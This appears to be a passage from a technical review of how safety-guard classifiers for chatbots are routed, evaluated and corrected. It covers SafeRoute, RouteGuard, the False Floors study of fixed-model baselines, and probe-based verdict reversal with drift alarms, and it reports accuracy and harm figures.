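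Suppose the small guard labels a certain kind of exchange safe, the large guard labels it harmful, and annotators label it harmful 70% of the time. The best router calls the large guard and is wrong in the other 30% of cases, however many examples it was trained on. The oracle is never wrong on these exchanges because it uses each annotator's label to choose the guard.

SafeRoute's router is also at a disadvantage because it receives only the small guard's features. Adding the large guard's features improved the router's accuracy in early tests but made the system slower than running the large guard on every input.

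Labels for harm are often uncertain. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used a language model to apply a written safety policy, and its labels matched human labels on 93.0% of their WildGuardMix items. The 7% mismatch rate is higher than the share of test exchanges that SafeRoute marks as hard (5.27%). Some mismatches may come from the language model's mistakes or from differences between policies, so the rate doesn't measure unavoidable error. Changing a label can change whether an exchange is marked as hard only where the smaller and larger guards disagree.

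Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three language models label 32,460 conversations as safe or harmful and name the type of harm. The models disagreed on 12,327 conversations (38%), and people then decided the labels for those.

The RouteGuard system trains its router on a target that is easier to predict, which is the set of domains a conversation violates. Each of its five small guards specializes in one domain, such as cybersecurity or physical harm. The target comes from the label, but the topic is usually clear from the text. With a larger router, an F1 score averaged over the types of harm rose from 67.8% to 70.2%.

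For comparison, the researchers trained five general guards that differed only in their random seeds. The router's target was now the group of guards whose combined verdict best matched the label, and using a larger router helped little. Which of several nearly identical guards is right may be largely luck, as it was for the vision-language models trained with five seeds.

RouteGuard did only slightly better than the best single guard on familiar sources, with 71.0% against 70.5% on the same score. On two sources kept out of training, its accuracy in telling safe from harmful was 87.1%, against 84.8% for the best single guard tested. Its router can also judge a conversation safe and skip all five guards, so a harmful conversation that it misjudges as safe gets no further check.

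### Choosing the comparison model when requests change

SafeRoute is easy to compare with a fixed choice because it has only two guards, and the large one has the higher F1 on all six test sets. Choosing one fixed model is harder when there are many, especially if future requests differ from past ones. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines routers that choose which chatbot will answer a request, and measures harm as the share of requests that receive a harmful reply.

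The main test uses the recorded replies of 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories from the benchmark HELM Safety. It compares the router with two versions of the best fixed choice. The first is the model that did best on the training requests. The second is the model that did best on the test requests, which a developer can identify only in hindsight. On the test requests, the second can never have more harm than the first.

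With random splits, choosing the comparison model on the test requests lowered its harm by 0.003 to 0.030, depending on the number of models. When whole categories were held out of training, the reduction was 0.045 to 0.113. The safest model on familiar categories may not be the safest on a new one. The next table shows harm from a separate run with categories held out, where the smallest reduction was 0.043.

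| Models in the pool | Fixed choice from test requests | Fixed choice from training requests | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

The router loses to the first fixed choice at every pool size and beats the second. With 44 models, each test group had at least one model that gave no harmful replies, so even a perfect router could only tie with the model chosen in hindsight. Shihab and colleagues prove that choosing the best fixed model on the test sample makes the oracle's lead look smaller, on average, than it is.

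At least 98% of the router's average gain over the realistic comparison came from picking a better fixed model, so the gain isn't evidence that the router matched models to requests. The median difference was zero, and after tuning the router nearly always sent every request in a held-out group to the same model. With random splits, where the test categories also appeared in training, the router used different models for different requests and beat even the fixed choice made in hindsight.

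The size of the effect varies widely. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had planned in advance. The advantage is 0.113 when a reply counts as harmful if either of two automated judges flags it, but falls to 0.012 under one of the judges alone. On LLMRouterBench, using test data to choose the comparison model made no difference with the full pool of 20 models. Bhatti and Vaddina could not repeat the analysis for SafeRoute because its developers had not released results for individual queries.

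### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A system can correct some of a guard's mistakes without calling a larger model. In Regime-Conditional Verification, Sandoval and Topcu train probes on a guard's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict is right. If the estimate is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

The system has separate probes for "safe" and "harmful" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "harmful" verdict raises a false alarm. A shared calibration can misstate the reliability of both. Suppose that at a certain probe score, "safe" verdicts are right 95% of the time and "harmful" verdicts 70%, and nine in ten verdicts are "safe". A shared calibration would report 92.5% for both, overstating the reliability of the "harmful" verdicts by 22.5 points.

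Using separate probes raised agreement with the policy labels in all 60 paired comparisons, which covered three guards, two datasets and ten random splits. Calibrating each of these probes separately changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points, so most of the benefit came from letting each probe use different signs of error.

| Guard and dataset | Agreement with policy labels | Share of missed harm caught | False-alarm rate |
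|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

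The share of missed harm that the larger model catches overstates the net reduction in missed harm, because it leaves out cases where the larger model reverses a correct "harmful" verdict and lets new harm through. Agreement with the labels includes these mistakes, but the table doesn't show them separately.

The internal state is particularly useful for finding harm that the guard missed. Probes that used only the guard's decision score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less of this harm, because the guard had confidently labeled many of the missed cases "safe". Escalating cases based on low confidence would miss them too.

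The probes learn one policy, which may differ from other people's judgment. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six cases. On WildGuardMix, agreement fell from 95.0% to 94.6% for Llama-Guard-3 and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard, whose training data came from the same source.

The same estimates can reveal a change in traffic without new labels. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm to Llama-Guard-3's traffic, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic. After an alarm, people label a sample of new cases and the developer retrains the probes, which restored performance to near its earlier level in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers added several categories one after another, two of the later ones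 triggered no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels new cases, so harm that gets through can go unnoticed.
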